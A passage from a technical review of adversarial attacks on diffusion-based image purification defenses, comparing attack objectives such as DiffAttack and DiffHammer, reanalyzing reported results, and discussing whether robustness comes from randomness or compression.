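The bound is too loose to show this. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, but if the attacker changes every color value by the full 8/255, the term containing δ is about 1.41 at every noise level in DiffPure's chain on CIFAR-10, so the inequality would hold even if S were zero. A large S would not prove that the network had failed, because a network that had learned the distribution of clean images perfectly would still have a large S if the purifier's images followed a different distribution.

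### Which perturbations the loss favors

At the clean end of the chain, the loss can even favor perturbations that the purifier erases, which don't help the attacker. Suppose the purifier keeps a fraction k of a small change in some direction. A change of size c then moves the input by c and the purified image by kc, so the gap between them shifts by (1 − k)c. A purifier might keep 0.1 percent of a change in fine grain, so the gap shifts by almost all of c. It might keep 90 percent of a change in overall brightness, so the gap shifts by only a tenth of c.

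The loss is more useful where the purifier amplifies changes. In the earlier example with two possible clean values, the derivative halfway between them was 8.6, so a small change there shifts the gap by 7.6 times its own size. That change also pushes the purified image towards one of the two values, which could be the wrong one. The loss may therefore help on some images and purifiers and waste the attacker's perturbation on others.

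The point in the chain where the attacker applies the loss also matters, but Kang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how. When they introduce the loss, they say that applying it at large time steps, where the images are noisiest, relieves the problem of vanishing and exploding gradients. When they discuss their experiment on time steps, they say that the problem occurs at large time steps but not at small ones.

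The first account fits the structure of the chain. Denoising starts from the noisiest image, so a loss at a large time step is only a few network evaluations away from the input. But the gap between the noising and denoising processes is zero at the largest time step, where they share the same image, and reflects only a few denoising steps just below it. At small time steps the gap reflects nearly all of the purification, but the gradient also has to pass back through nearly all of it.

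Kang and colleagues applied the loss to a third of the time steps, taken from the lowest third of the noise levels, the highest third, or evenly from the whole range. The attack was strongest when the loss was spread evenly. One would expect this if each end of the chain had a different weakness, but it does not show which end has the gradient problem.

Kang and colleagues also concede that the added loss does not repair the gradient of the classification loss. They expect it to help indirectly, because a badly reconstructed image is more likely to be misclassified. If the classification gradient had vanished, the attack would be disrupting the purifier's reconstruction without a gradient to direct it toward a wrong label.

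### DiffAttack's results

The table compares DiffAttack with the adjoint attack from the original DiffPure evaluation. All results are for DiffPure under an L-infinity limit, with each image purified once at the end.

| Dataset and classifier | Limit | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 8/255 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
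| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 4/255 | 81.25% | 75.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 43.18% | 32.81% |

DiffAttack was much stronger than the adjoint attack, but it differed in more than the added loss. According to Kang and colleagues, it also used exact gradients and kept attacking images that had already been misclassified in a single run. Either change could have strengthened the attack without the new loss. A run without the added loss (λ = 0) would have isolated its effect, but the paper does not include one.

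It does include three other values of λ, with robust accuracy of 54.69 percent at λ = 0.1, 46.88 percent at λ = 1 and 53.12 percent at λ = 10. Taken at face value, the eight-point difference between the first two is evidence that the loss helped.

That evidence may be weaker than it appears. Kang and colleagues report testing 512 images and averaging over three random seeds. Yet every DiffAttack result in the table, and all three in the test of λ, is a multiple of 1/64, which would be very unlikely for averages over 512 images. If the attack ran on only 64 images, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, and the difference between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 amounts to five images. The fall from 70.64 to 46.88 percent is too large for sampling error to explain.

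If DiffAttack kept the adjoint method on DiffPure, as Kassis and colleagues say, then the fall in robust accuracy came from its loss, its extra work on misclassified images, or both. Either way, an attacker can do as well without that loss. In the same year, Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84 percent using PGD with surrogate gradients and a plain classification loss.

Wang and colleagues, who later designed DiffHammer, compared the two kinds of objective on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure's average accuracy was 57.60 percent under AutoAttack with the added loss and 52.73 percent under PGD with only a classification loss. For GDMP, the figures were 52.83 and 49.41 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the gradients had the mismatched step sizes described earlier and the two attacks choose their steps differently. Still, even with the added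 loss, AutoAttack was weaker than ordinary PGD in these tests.

### The joint attack

Before DiffAttack, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) had designed an attack that acts on the purifier in the opposite way. Their joint attack moves the input towards images that the purifier would produce, presumably so that the purifier will change it less. One version uses the score network:

x → x + η · [ ½ sign(s(x)) + ½ sign(∇L) ]

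where η is the step size and s(x) is the score network's estimate of the direction that makes the image more probable. The other version replaces s(x) with g(x) − x, the change that the purifier makes to the image. Both parts of the update are signs with equal weight, so a color value moves only where they agree. Where they disagree, they cancel.

Yang and colleagues, who wanted to stop image generators from copying photographs, formalized both strategies as objectives. An attacker can minimize ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖, so that the perturbation survives purification, or maximize it, so that the purifier damages the image. The researchers judged minimization too hard because it has to be combined with whatever harm the perturbation is meant to do afterwards, and because the purifier's random variation in their tests was far larger than the difference between a clean image and its adversarial version.

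The joint attack did poorly against DiffPure in both later comparisons. Kang and colleagues measured 72.74 percent robust accuracy under the score version of the attack and 77.83 percent under the other version, compared with 78.13 percent under BPDA. Wang and colleagues found the score version weaker, with average accuracies of 77.70 percent under the score version and 64.24 percent under the other, compared with 70.74 percent under BPDA. They attribute the joint attack's weakness to taking its classification gradient at the purified image, as BPDA does, which gives it almost no information about how the purifier responds to its input.

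### DiffHammer's selective attack

DiffHammer keeps the classification loss but changes which purification runs count toward it. EOT gives every random run equal weight, which works well if one perturbation can fool most of them. But if half of the runs mislabel an image only when the attacker brightens a certain patch, and the other half only when the attacker darkens it, the two gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma. The attacker could still fool half of the runs by ignoring the other half.

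DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of runs that share a weakness. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times and compute the classifier's gradient uᵢ at each purified image.
2. Search for one change to the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible, using a straight-line estimate of how each loss would respond.
3. Give each run a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1, which is higher if its estimated loss after that change is higher.
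4. Add up the weighted gradients and pass the total back through a single representative run.
5. Blend the result with the gradient from the previous step and update the image.

The gradient in step 4 is

Ĵᵀ · (1/n) · Σᵢ qᵢ uᵢ

where Ĵ is the Jacobian of the representative run and n is the number of runs. An exact calculation would use a separate Jacobian for each run. Wang and colleagues found that doing so lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points and took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's Jacobian altogether raised accuracy by 27 points. The attacker evidently needs to know how the purifier responds to its input, but one run provides most of that information.

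Wang and colleagues prove that averaging can do worse than targeting one group of runs if the best perturbations for two groups are far enough apart. The proof assumes that each group's loss has a single smooth peak, which is not generally true of neural networks. They also report that the gradients of selected and rejected runs differ clearly for real purifiers. But DiffHammer had sorted the runs using closely related gradients, so some difference would appear even if the runs did not form natural groups.

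DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54 percent, ten points lower than PGD did, and came close to its best result within about 20 steps. The paper's tests of individual components do not include a version with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of this advantage came from selecting runs and how much from blending gradients or from the different update rule.

### The same objectives with accurate gradients

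Kassis and colleagues used DiffGrad, their corrected gradient code, to compare the plain classification loss with DiffAttack and DiffHammer. This is the fairest comparison so far because every attack had accurate gradients. Each test used 256 images.

| Purifier and test | Success rule | Classification loss only | DiffAttack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 39.45% | 39.45% | 38.28% |
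| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-ten | 17.19% | 15.63% | 10.16% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 16.80% | 14.45% | 25.39% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-ten | 7.03% | 3.91% | 7.81% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet with DeiT-S | Majority vote | 32.81% | 42.21% | – |
| DiffPure, ImageNet with DeiT-S | Worst-of-eight | 21.09% | 25.00% | – |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack's extra loss is unnecessary and can do harm. The ImageNet result supports them, since DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was more than nine points (about 24 images) higher with the extra loss. On CIFAR-10, however, DiffAttack tied with the plain loss in one comparison and was slightly stronger in three. Its majority-vote advantage on GDMP was only six images and may be chance, but nothing in the CIFAR-10 results suggests that the extra loss did harm.

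The results for DiffHammer depend on the success rule. Against DiffPure, it was seven percentage points stronger than the plain loss under worst-of-ten but only one point stronger under the majority vote. Against GDMP, it was about equal under worst-of-ten and almost nine points weaker under the majority vote. Kassis and colleagues attribute the worst-of-ten differences to random variation and judge the attacks by the majority vote alone. But the seven-point difference on DiffPure is 18 of 256 images, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

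DiffHammer's design explains this better. An attack that sacrifices some runs to succeed on others suits worst-of-ten, where one wrong label is enough. If it fooled half of the runs, it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time under that rule, but roughly half the time against a majority vote, where the attacker also needs the runs that DiffHammer leaves out. An evaluator should therefore choose an objective that matches the success rule. DiffHammer's selective attack remains a reasonable choice for an attacker who can resubmit an image.

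### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kassis and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect the plain loss to suffice. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an attack that follows the exact gradient of the classification loss, averaged over many purification runs. They interpret the theorem as showing that this attack targets the score network instead of the classifier and forces the purifier to generate adversarial images.

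**The attacker's goal is an average.** The attacker wants to raise Q(x), the expected probability of a wrong label:

Q(x) = E[ 1 − p(y | x̂(0)) ]

where x̂(0) is the purified image and p(y | x̂(0)) is the classifier's probability for the correct label.

**The average runs over purification paths.** A path is the full sequence of images from the first noisy one to the purified one. Once the purified image is fixed, the classifier's output no longer depends on the input, so the input affects the average only by making some paths more likely than others.

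**The functions are smooth.** This allows the gradient to move inside the average:

∇Q(x) = ∫ [ 1 − p(y | x̂(0)) ] · ∇p(path | x) d(path)

The classifier's answer appears here as a fixed weight, and the gradient acts only on the probabilities of the paths.

**The attack estimates this gradient.** Fixing the random draws turns each path into an ordinary function of the input, so the same gradient is also

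∇Q(x) = −E[ ∇p(y | x̂(0)) ]

with the average taken over random draws. The attacker computes exactly this with backpropagation and EOT, and the estimate improves as the number of draws grows.

These premises hold for a smooth purifier, and together they prove that the two formulas give the same gradient. Kassis and colleagues go beyond this result when they write the score network's weights as a function of the input and say that the attack optimizes those weights. The weights stay fixed during an attack, and only the images that the network receives change.

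The attack targets both the purifier and the classifier. The claim that it targets only the purifier relies on the path formula, which does not include the classifier's gradient. In the other formula for the same attack, backpropagation starts from that gradient.

The theorem also contains no perturbation limit, so it describes the direction in which the attack moves but not how far the attacker must go to change a label. Its argument applies equally well to randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, because an attacker who follows the averaged gradient shifts the distribution of those copies in a harmful direction. Yet for some images there is a proof that no sufficiently small perturbation can change the vote, so the argument cannot show that a purifier is vulnerable to small perturbations.

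Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a purifier can be hard to steer. They used PGD to raise a diffusion model's own training loss and compared its internal signals for clean and perturbed images. The differences grew in the middle of the network's later layers but had mostly faded by the output. The purified images kept their overall structure, and the perturbations mainly affected fine detail. The attack was meant to spoil photographs for image generators, and a classifier may be sensitive to detail that barely matters for that purpose. Even so, access to the gradient did not give them full control over the purifier's output.

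The theorem is more useful for choosing an attack objective. An exact classification gradient already includes the input's effect on every purification step, so an attacker does not need a separate loss to influence the purifier. For a small enough step of a given size, no direction raises the classification loss faster than the gradient direction. Over many larger steps, another objective may still help the attack get past a flat region or a local peak, so researchers need to test whether a given objective is worth adding.

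The evidence that small perturbations defeat diffusion purifiers also comes from experiments, such as the fall in DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy from 91 to 39 percent. The theorem also does not show that a successful attack makes the purified images unnatural, since a classifier can mislabel natural images too.

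## Adversarial examples that a perfect purifier would leave unchanged

All the attacks so far were on real purifiers, so a defender could blame the failures on imperfect models and hope that better ones will hold up. That hope depends on an argument about projection, which means replacing an image with the nearest one on the data manifold, the small region of image space where natural images are thought to lie. The argument has three premises:

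1. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
2. Projection returns them to it, close to the original image.
3. The classifier is reliable on the manifold.

If all three were true, a perfect purifier would make an ordinary classifier robust. But if the classifier mislabels even one natural image within the perturbation limit, an attacker can submit that image, and a perfect purifier would return it unchanged.

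### What "manifold" refers to

Purification papers use the word "manifold" for three different things. One is the true data manifold, which contains the images that could really occur. Nobody can describe it exactly for photographs, so no purifier projects onto it.

A generator's manifold is the set of images it can produce. Defense-GAN projects an input onto this set by searching for the closest generator output. The set can leave out real images and include unrealistic ones, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that a generator's output is not guaranteed to be close to a real image.

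PixelDefend and diffusion purifiers use regions of images to which a model assigns high probability. These regions have no sharp boundary, so an image can only be more or less probable. A model may also assign high probability to an image that no camera would record.

### Whether adversarial examples leave the manifold

Song and colleagues, who designed PixelDefend, tested the first premise by ranking each image's probability among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread almost evenly through the ranking, while adversarial images clustered near the bottom. But they report that their model easily detected changes that made an image less probable, not changes that made it more probable. The attacks they tested were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the image probable.

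Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance to the manifold more directly. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so they knew exactly which images were possible. They attacked a classifier with PGD and projected each adversarial image back onto this known manifold. The projection almost always returned the original image, so the perturbation had pointed almost straight off the manifold.

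This is the best evidence for the first two premises, but the projection used the correct letter, which a purifier is not given. Stutz and colleagues fixed the letter and font at their true values and searched only over shifts, shears, scales and rotations. The experiment shows that the original image was the nearest version of the correct letter, but a different letter could have been nearer.

They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbors. But almost any perturbation would leave such a space nearly at a right angle. The images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would typically have about 97 percent of its length outside a 50-dimensional space. The result therefore does not distinguish adversarial perturbations from harmless ones such as random noise.

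### What an ideal diffusion purifier would return

Kassis and colleagues cite a formula from earlier work for the output of a diffusion purifier with a perfect score network. Given an input xₐ, the relative probability that it returns an image u is

p(u) · exp( −α(t*) · ‖u − xₐ‖² / (2(1 − α(t*))) )

where p(u) is the probability of u among natural images and α(t*) is the share of the image's variance that survives the noising. The purifier favors images that are both probable and close to the input. It should therefore rarely return an improbable image, adversarial or not, but the formula gives it no reason to avoid a probable image that the classifier happens to get wrong.

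The formula also shows how improbable a perturbation must make an image before the purifier is more likely to return the original. If an attacker changes every color value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 and DiffPure uses its normal noise level, the exponential term favors the attacked image by a factor of about e⁵². The original is then the more likely output only if it is more than e⁵² times as probable among natural images. Spread over 3,072 color values, that ratio is only about 0.024 bits per value. Pixel-sized noise probably lowers an image's probability by much more than this, so an ideal purifier would remove it, but a smoother change might not reach the threshold. This is a rough guide because it compares only two of the many images the purifier could return.

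### Errors on a manifold that is known exactly

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses artificial data to test whether a classifier is reliable on the manifold. Each data point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A small neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million.

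They then ran PGD but rescaled the point to its original distance from the center after each step, so it stayed on its sphere and its true label never changed. This attack did find errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A perfect purifier for these data would move each input to the nearer of the two spheres. It would return all these adversarial examples unchanged, because they are already on the correct sphere.

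Gilmer and colleagues also proved that such errors must be close to most points. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The best case for the defender is to have all the errors together in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1 percent of the surface has to reach nearly that far, and most points are close to its edge. In 500 dimensions, the bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 percent and 0.23 for one in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance.

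The bound does not constrain a classifier with no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues trained one, using a simpler network suited to the problem and unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, the same network also made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples.

The bound may have little relevance to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured, low-dimensional manifold. In 10 dimensions, the bound for a 1 percent error rate is 0.74 instead of 0.10, and Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors when they trained the first network in fewer than 100 dimensions. The geometric argument against defenders is much weaker if the data manifold has as few dimensions as they often assume.

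### On-manifold adversarial examples in images

Stutz and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in images. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as one that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. The condition on the label matters because moving along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then labels the image "6" is correct.

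To meet this condition, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. They encoded an image as a short list of numbers, used gradients to change those numbers, and decoded the result. For handwritten characters and clothing, the changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The attack worked, but they found these examples much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples.

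They limited how far each number in the code could move but not how far the pixels could, and removing a collar can change some pixels by far more than 8/255. The examples therefore show that the classifiers made errors on or near the manifold, but they don't show that those errors lie within the usual pixel limits of a given photograph.

Stutz and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the classifier made fewer errors on clean test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on unfamiliar images. If so, a purifier could remove the perturbations that leave the manifold, and better training could reduce the errors that remain on it.

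### The search through Defense-GAN's outputs

Athalye and colleagues could test projection on a real defense, Defense-GAN, because its generator defines a manifold that an attacker can search. The attack in the original Defense-GAN paper differentiated through the defense's own search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, it fooled the most vulnerable classifier on only 30 percent of images, which Athalye and colleagues took as a sign of broken gradients.

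They avoided those gradients with the reparameterization method, searching among the generator's outputs. For an MNIST image x, they looked for a vector z whose image G(z) was close to x but misclassified. The search started from the vector whose image was closest to x and ran for 50,000 gradient steps, taking less than a minute per image.

The search succeeded on every image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average L2 distance between G(z) and the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier. Restricting the attacker to the generator's manifold therefore increased the necessary perturbation by 46 percent.

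A perfect projector would return such an image unchanged, because the generator output closest to G(z) is G(z) itself. *Defense-GAN* proposes flagging an image as an attack if it lies too far from its reconstruction, but a perfect projector would make that distance zero for these adversarial examples, so the detector would miss them. Clean images would be more likely to be flagged, because the generator can usually only approximate them.

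### How errors in the projection protected Defense-GAN

When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the real Defense-GAN, the attack failed. Defense-GAN starts its search from random vectors, and gradient descent often stops at an output near G(z) instead of reaching G(z). That small shift was probably enough to restore the correct label, because the attack minimizes the change to an image and so tends to leave it just past the classifier's decision boundary.

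They then tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45 percent of images, leaving 55 percent accuracy. Their appendix also gives the success rate as 50 percent. The largest successful perturbation had an L2 norm of about 4.0, nearly twice the average distance that was enough against a perfect projector.

Defense-GAN was harder to break because its search did not always find the closest output. If it had, the first attack would have succeeded on every image. Nobody had designed these search errors as a defense, and an attacker could account for them.

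Jalal and colleagues did so by adding noise to the generated image during the attack. They maximized

E[ L( f( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ ), y ) ]

where L is a loss that grows as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, τ is random noise and σ sets the size of the shift. They averaged over 100 noise draws at each step and kept G(z) within a distance of 4.0 from the original image. The attack favors images that stay misclassified after a small shift in almost any direction, so an inexact search is much less likely to rescue them.

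With σ = 0.5 and the settings Athalye and colleagues had used (20,000 search steps and 20 restarts), Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3 percent. The original settings of 200 steps and 10 restarts gave reconstructions that varied much more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ between 1 and 3.5 for each image. Accuracy under these settings fell to 5 percent.

The 3 percent figure is the better evidence, because six attempts per image give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck.

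Both figures also depend on a large perturbation limit. An L2 distance of 4.0 equals turning 16 pixels from black to white, enough to add a short stroke to a digit. When training robust MNIST classifiers, Jalal and colleagues used limits of 1.5 and 2.5. The attack shows that projection failed at 4.0, where BPDA had succeeded less than half the time, but it does not show how well projection would have worked at those smaller limits.

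### Searching for pairs of generated images

The attack on Defense-GAN adapts a broader search that Jalal and colleagues call the overpowered attack. If a real image and its adversarial version are at most ε apart, and each lies within η of the generated image that replaces it, then the two generated images are at most 2η + ε apart. An evaluator can therefore search directly for two vectors, z and z′, whose generated images are within this distance but receive very different outputs from the classifier.

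If no such pair exists, projection is safe for all real images within η of the generator's outputs, even when an attacker controls the projection's errors. Even if a pair exists, it may be harmless, because there may be no real image nearby.

Jalal and colleagues tried the search on a classifier that labeled photographs of celebrities as male or female. Of the pairs they generated, 93 percent met the distance limit, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57 percent of those. The images often combined features of both classes, so some may have had no clear correct label. The complete system, which projected each image before classifying it, gave both images in every pair the same label. Jalal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the projection, as with Defense-GAN.

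### The low-frequency attack

Diffusion purifiers have no short vector z for an attacker to search over. Kassis and colleagues instead looked for changes that the purifier would be unlikely to remove. Ordinary attacks often change neighboring pixels in unrelated ways, and the purifier's noise easily hides such changes. A low-frequency change alters whole neighborhoods of pixels together, so more of it should survive. The earlier Gaussian example gives a reason to expect this, since the ideal purifier there removes fine grain but keeps broad changes in brightness.

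They adapted UnMarker, an attack designed to remove watermarks from images. It passes the image through a series of filters. An ordinary filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood and uses the same weights everywhere, so any setting strong enough to change the label would damage the whole image. UnMarker's filters have separate weights for every pixel, and the attacker optimizes them all. The filters also give less weight to neighbors of a very different color, which helps preserve edges.

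The attack works as follows:

1. Set every filter to leave the image unchanged.
2. Add a direct change δ to the pixels, initially zero, and pass the result through the filters, which spread the change over neighboring pixels.
3. Purify several copies of the filtered image and compute the classifier's loss.
4. Measure how different the filtered image looks from the original, and add a penalty if the difference is above the limit.
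5. Use gradients through the whole purifier to update both δ and the filter weights, then repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, the series had four filters, which covered neighborhoods of between 3 by 3 and 7 by 7 pixels.

The limit in step 4 replaces the usual limit on each color value. Kassis and colleagues allowed an LPIPS distance of 0.05. LPIPS measures visual similarity by comparing a neural network's internal responses to two images. They took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and present it as a guarantee that the changes are imperceptible. They provide example images but did not test the changes with human viewers.

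Each label came from a majority vote, over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet:

| Purifier | Dataset | Classifiers tested | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.19% | 2.73% to 3.13% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 3 | 72.54% to 77.34% | 0% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.19% to 93.36% | 0% to 0.39% |
| GDMP | ImageNet | 3 | 71.88% to 75.00% | 0% to 0.39% |

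These figures cannot be compared with results under a limit of 8/255 or 4/255, because the threat model is different. With the larger CIFAR-10 classifier and the same 128-run vote, DiffPure kept about 48 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The drop to 3.13 percent could mean that low-frequency changes survive purification better, or only that the new limit allows larger changes. Running PGD with the same gradients under the same LPIPS limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

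Other results from Kassis and colleagues suggest that the new limit matters a lot. StAdv, an older attack that moves pixels instead of recoloring them, also defeated every system under the majority vote, although it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures. The low-frequency attack also reduced accuracy to 0.78 percent with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, apparently with DiffPure in front of it. The low scores in the table are therefore not evidence that purification does worse than adversarial training under this threat model.

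The attack shows that the classifier mislabels these images after DiffPure or GDMP has purified them. It does not show that a perfect purifier would leave them unchanged, and no one has established how probable they are among natural images.

### Whether it helps that fewer perturbations survive

A defender can concede that some adversarial examples survive projection but argue that there are far fewer of them than without it. There is good evidence for this. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to obtain, and DiffPure keeps 48 percent accuracy under attack, while an ordinary classifier falls to about zero at the same perturbation limit.

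The number of perturbations that survive purification matters less than how close the nearest one is to the original input. An attacker needs only one, and gradients can lead to it even if such perturbations are extremely rare, as Gilmer and colleagues' search on the spheres showed. Projection helps if the nearest example that survives it lies beyond the perturbation limit.

On MNIST, perfect projection onto Defense-GAN's manifold would have raised the average distance from 1.45 to about 2.1. Adversarial training seems to have achieved more. Jalal and colleagues report that a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method labeled 76 percent of test images correctly under PGD at an L2 distance of 2.5. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and attacks differed.

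Jalal and colleagues also used their pairs of generated images to improve the classifier. They updated an adversarially trained classifier to give more similar outputs for 50 such pairs, then resumed ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. After about ten rounds of these two steps, accuracy under PGD at a distance of 1.5 rose from about 90 to 96 percent.

At a distance of 2.5, the new classifier kept 95 percent accuracy, although it was trained only on distances up to 1.5. The original adversarially trained classifier lost 14 points over the same range. The new classifier's small drop may mean that it had become much more robust, but it is also a warning sign of gradient masking. An attack that uses no gradients would help show which explanation is right.

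## Where the remaining robustness comes from

Real purifiers still resist many attacks at the standard perturbation limit. In *ADBM*'s exact-gradient test, DiffPure kept 45.83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where an ordinary classifier keeps almost none. Some researchers attribute the remaining robustness to randomness, because the attacker cannot prepare for noise that the purifier has not yet drawn. Others attribute it to compression, because the purifier shrinks small differences between images, including those the attacker adds. Kassis and colleagues expect better attacks to remove most of it.

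These explanations lead to different predictions. If randomness protects the image, accuracy should collapse once the attacker knows the random draws. If compression protects it, some accuracy should remain even then, and purifiers that compress more should keep more of it. If the attacks are too weak, accuracy should keep falling as they improve, even if the attacker doesn't know the draws.

### Attacks that know the random draws

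Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use at test time, which a real attacker might obtain by learning the seed of the random number generator. Their purifier followed DiffPure's procedure but used DDPM with a smaller network. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No random draws | 47.27% |
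| The noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing the noise from just one stage lowered robustness by 2 or 12 points, depending on the stage, but revealing the noise from both lowered it by 30 points, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Hiding the noise from either stage alone therefore provides much of the protection of hiding both.

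A purifier built on DDIM adds noise only once, before denoising, and it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation of DiffPure, that noise washes out the perturbation, because the same amount of noise should wash it out whether or not the attacker knows the noise values.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness. It doesn't follow that the robustness is an illusion. Let e(δ, r) be 1 if the perturbation δ fools the system under the random draws r, and 0 otherwise. With perfect attacks, the success rates would be

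draws known: average over r of [ max over δ of e(δ, r) ]

draws hidden: max over δ of [ average over r of e(δ, r) ]

An attacker who knows the draws succeeds at least as often as one who doesn't, because they can choose a different perturbation for every set of draws. In the earlier example, where half of the runs fail only if a patch is brighter and half only if it is darker, an attacker who knows the draws always succeeds, while one who doesn't know them succeeds half the time, however good the gradients are. The usual white-box threat model allows the defender to keep the draws secret, so some of the 30 points may be real protection.

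Liu and colleagues tried to show this directly. They assumed the attacker knew the noise would be one of 128 sets, and computed a single perturbation from the average gradient over all of them. It raised the loss much less than a perturbation made for one known set. But they used a one-step attack on 128 images, and an attack with more steps might have found a perturbation that worked on more of the sets.

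### Farther from the clean image, but closer together

The case for compression starts from a finding in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one. Defenders had often assumed that it moves the image closer. With a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean image was 1.08 after the attack and 3.64 after purification. Structural similarity to the clean image fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification moved images with harmless random noise away by about the same amount.

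The extra distance comes mostly from the purifier's randomness and does not mean that the perturbation survived. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly, the results lay about 3.28 from their average. When they fixed the random draws and purified many slightly different versions of one image, the versions' distance from their average fell from about 1.00 to 0.24. For any given set of draws, the purifier therefore moves nearby images together and shrinks their spread to about a quarter of its original size.

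Liu and Wei measure this shrinkage with the compression rate,

CR = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where η is a small random change and g uses the same draws both times. A low rate means strong compression, like the genuine flatness in the earlier Gaussian example. They attribute nearly all of it to the denoising, since the initial noising scales every change by almost the same factor, close to 1.

They also used the compression rate to predict robust accuracy. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255, so the purified system should be about as robust at 8/255 as the bare classifier is at 1.8/255. They tested this on three versions of the purifier against an attacker who knew the draws. "Reverse only" means that the purifier denoises the image without first adding noise.

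| Purifier | Distance from clean image | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.64 | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 3.08 | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 2.81 | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

DDIM's outputs were the closest to the clean images, yet it was the least robust. Ranking all three purifiers by compression rate gave the correct order of robustness. The rate also tracked robustness when Liu and Wei changed the amount of denoising. With 150 steps instead of 100, DDPM's rate fell to 0.201 and its accuracy rose to 35.3 percent, almost the same as the reverse-only purifier's at a similar rate.

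This measure uses random changes, but an attacker can search for the changes that the purifier compresses least. Liu and Wei's theory implies that such changes exist, because denoising mostly preserves variation along the data manifold. The prediction should therefore overestimate robustness against a good attack, as it did by six points for the reverse-only purifier.

The ImageNet results are a stronger reason for caution. The method predicts 42.2 percent accuracy for a DDPM purifier, but BPDA had already reduced a similar purifier to 29.5 percent in a separate test with known draws. The settings may have differed, since clean accuracy was 73.6 percent in one case and 68.5 percent in the other, but that 5-point gap is too small to explain the 13-point difference between the prediction and the test result.

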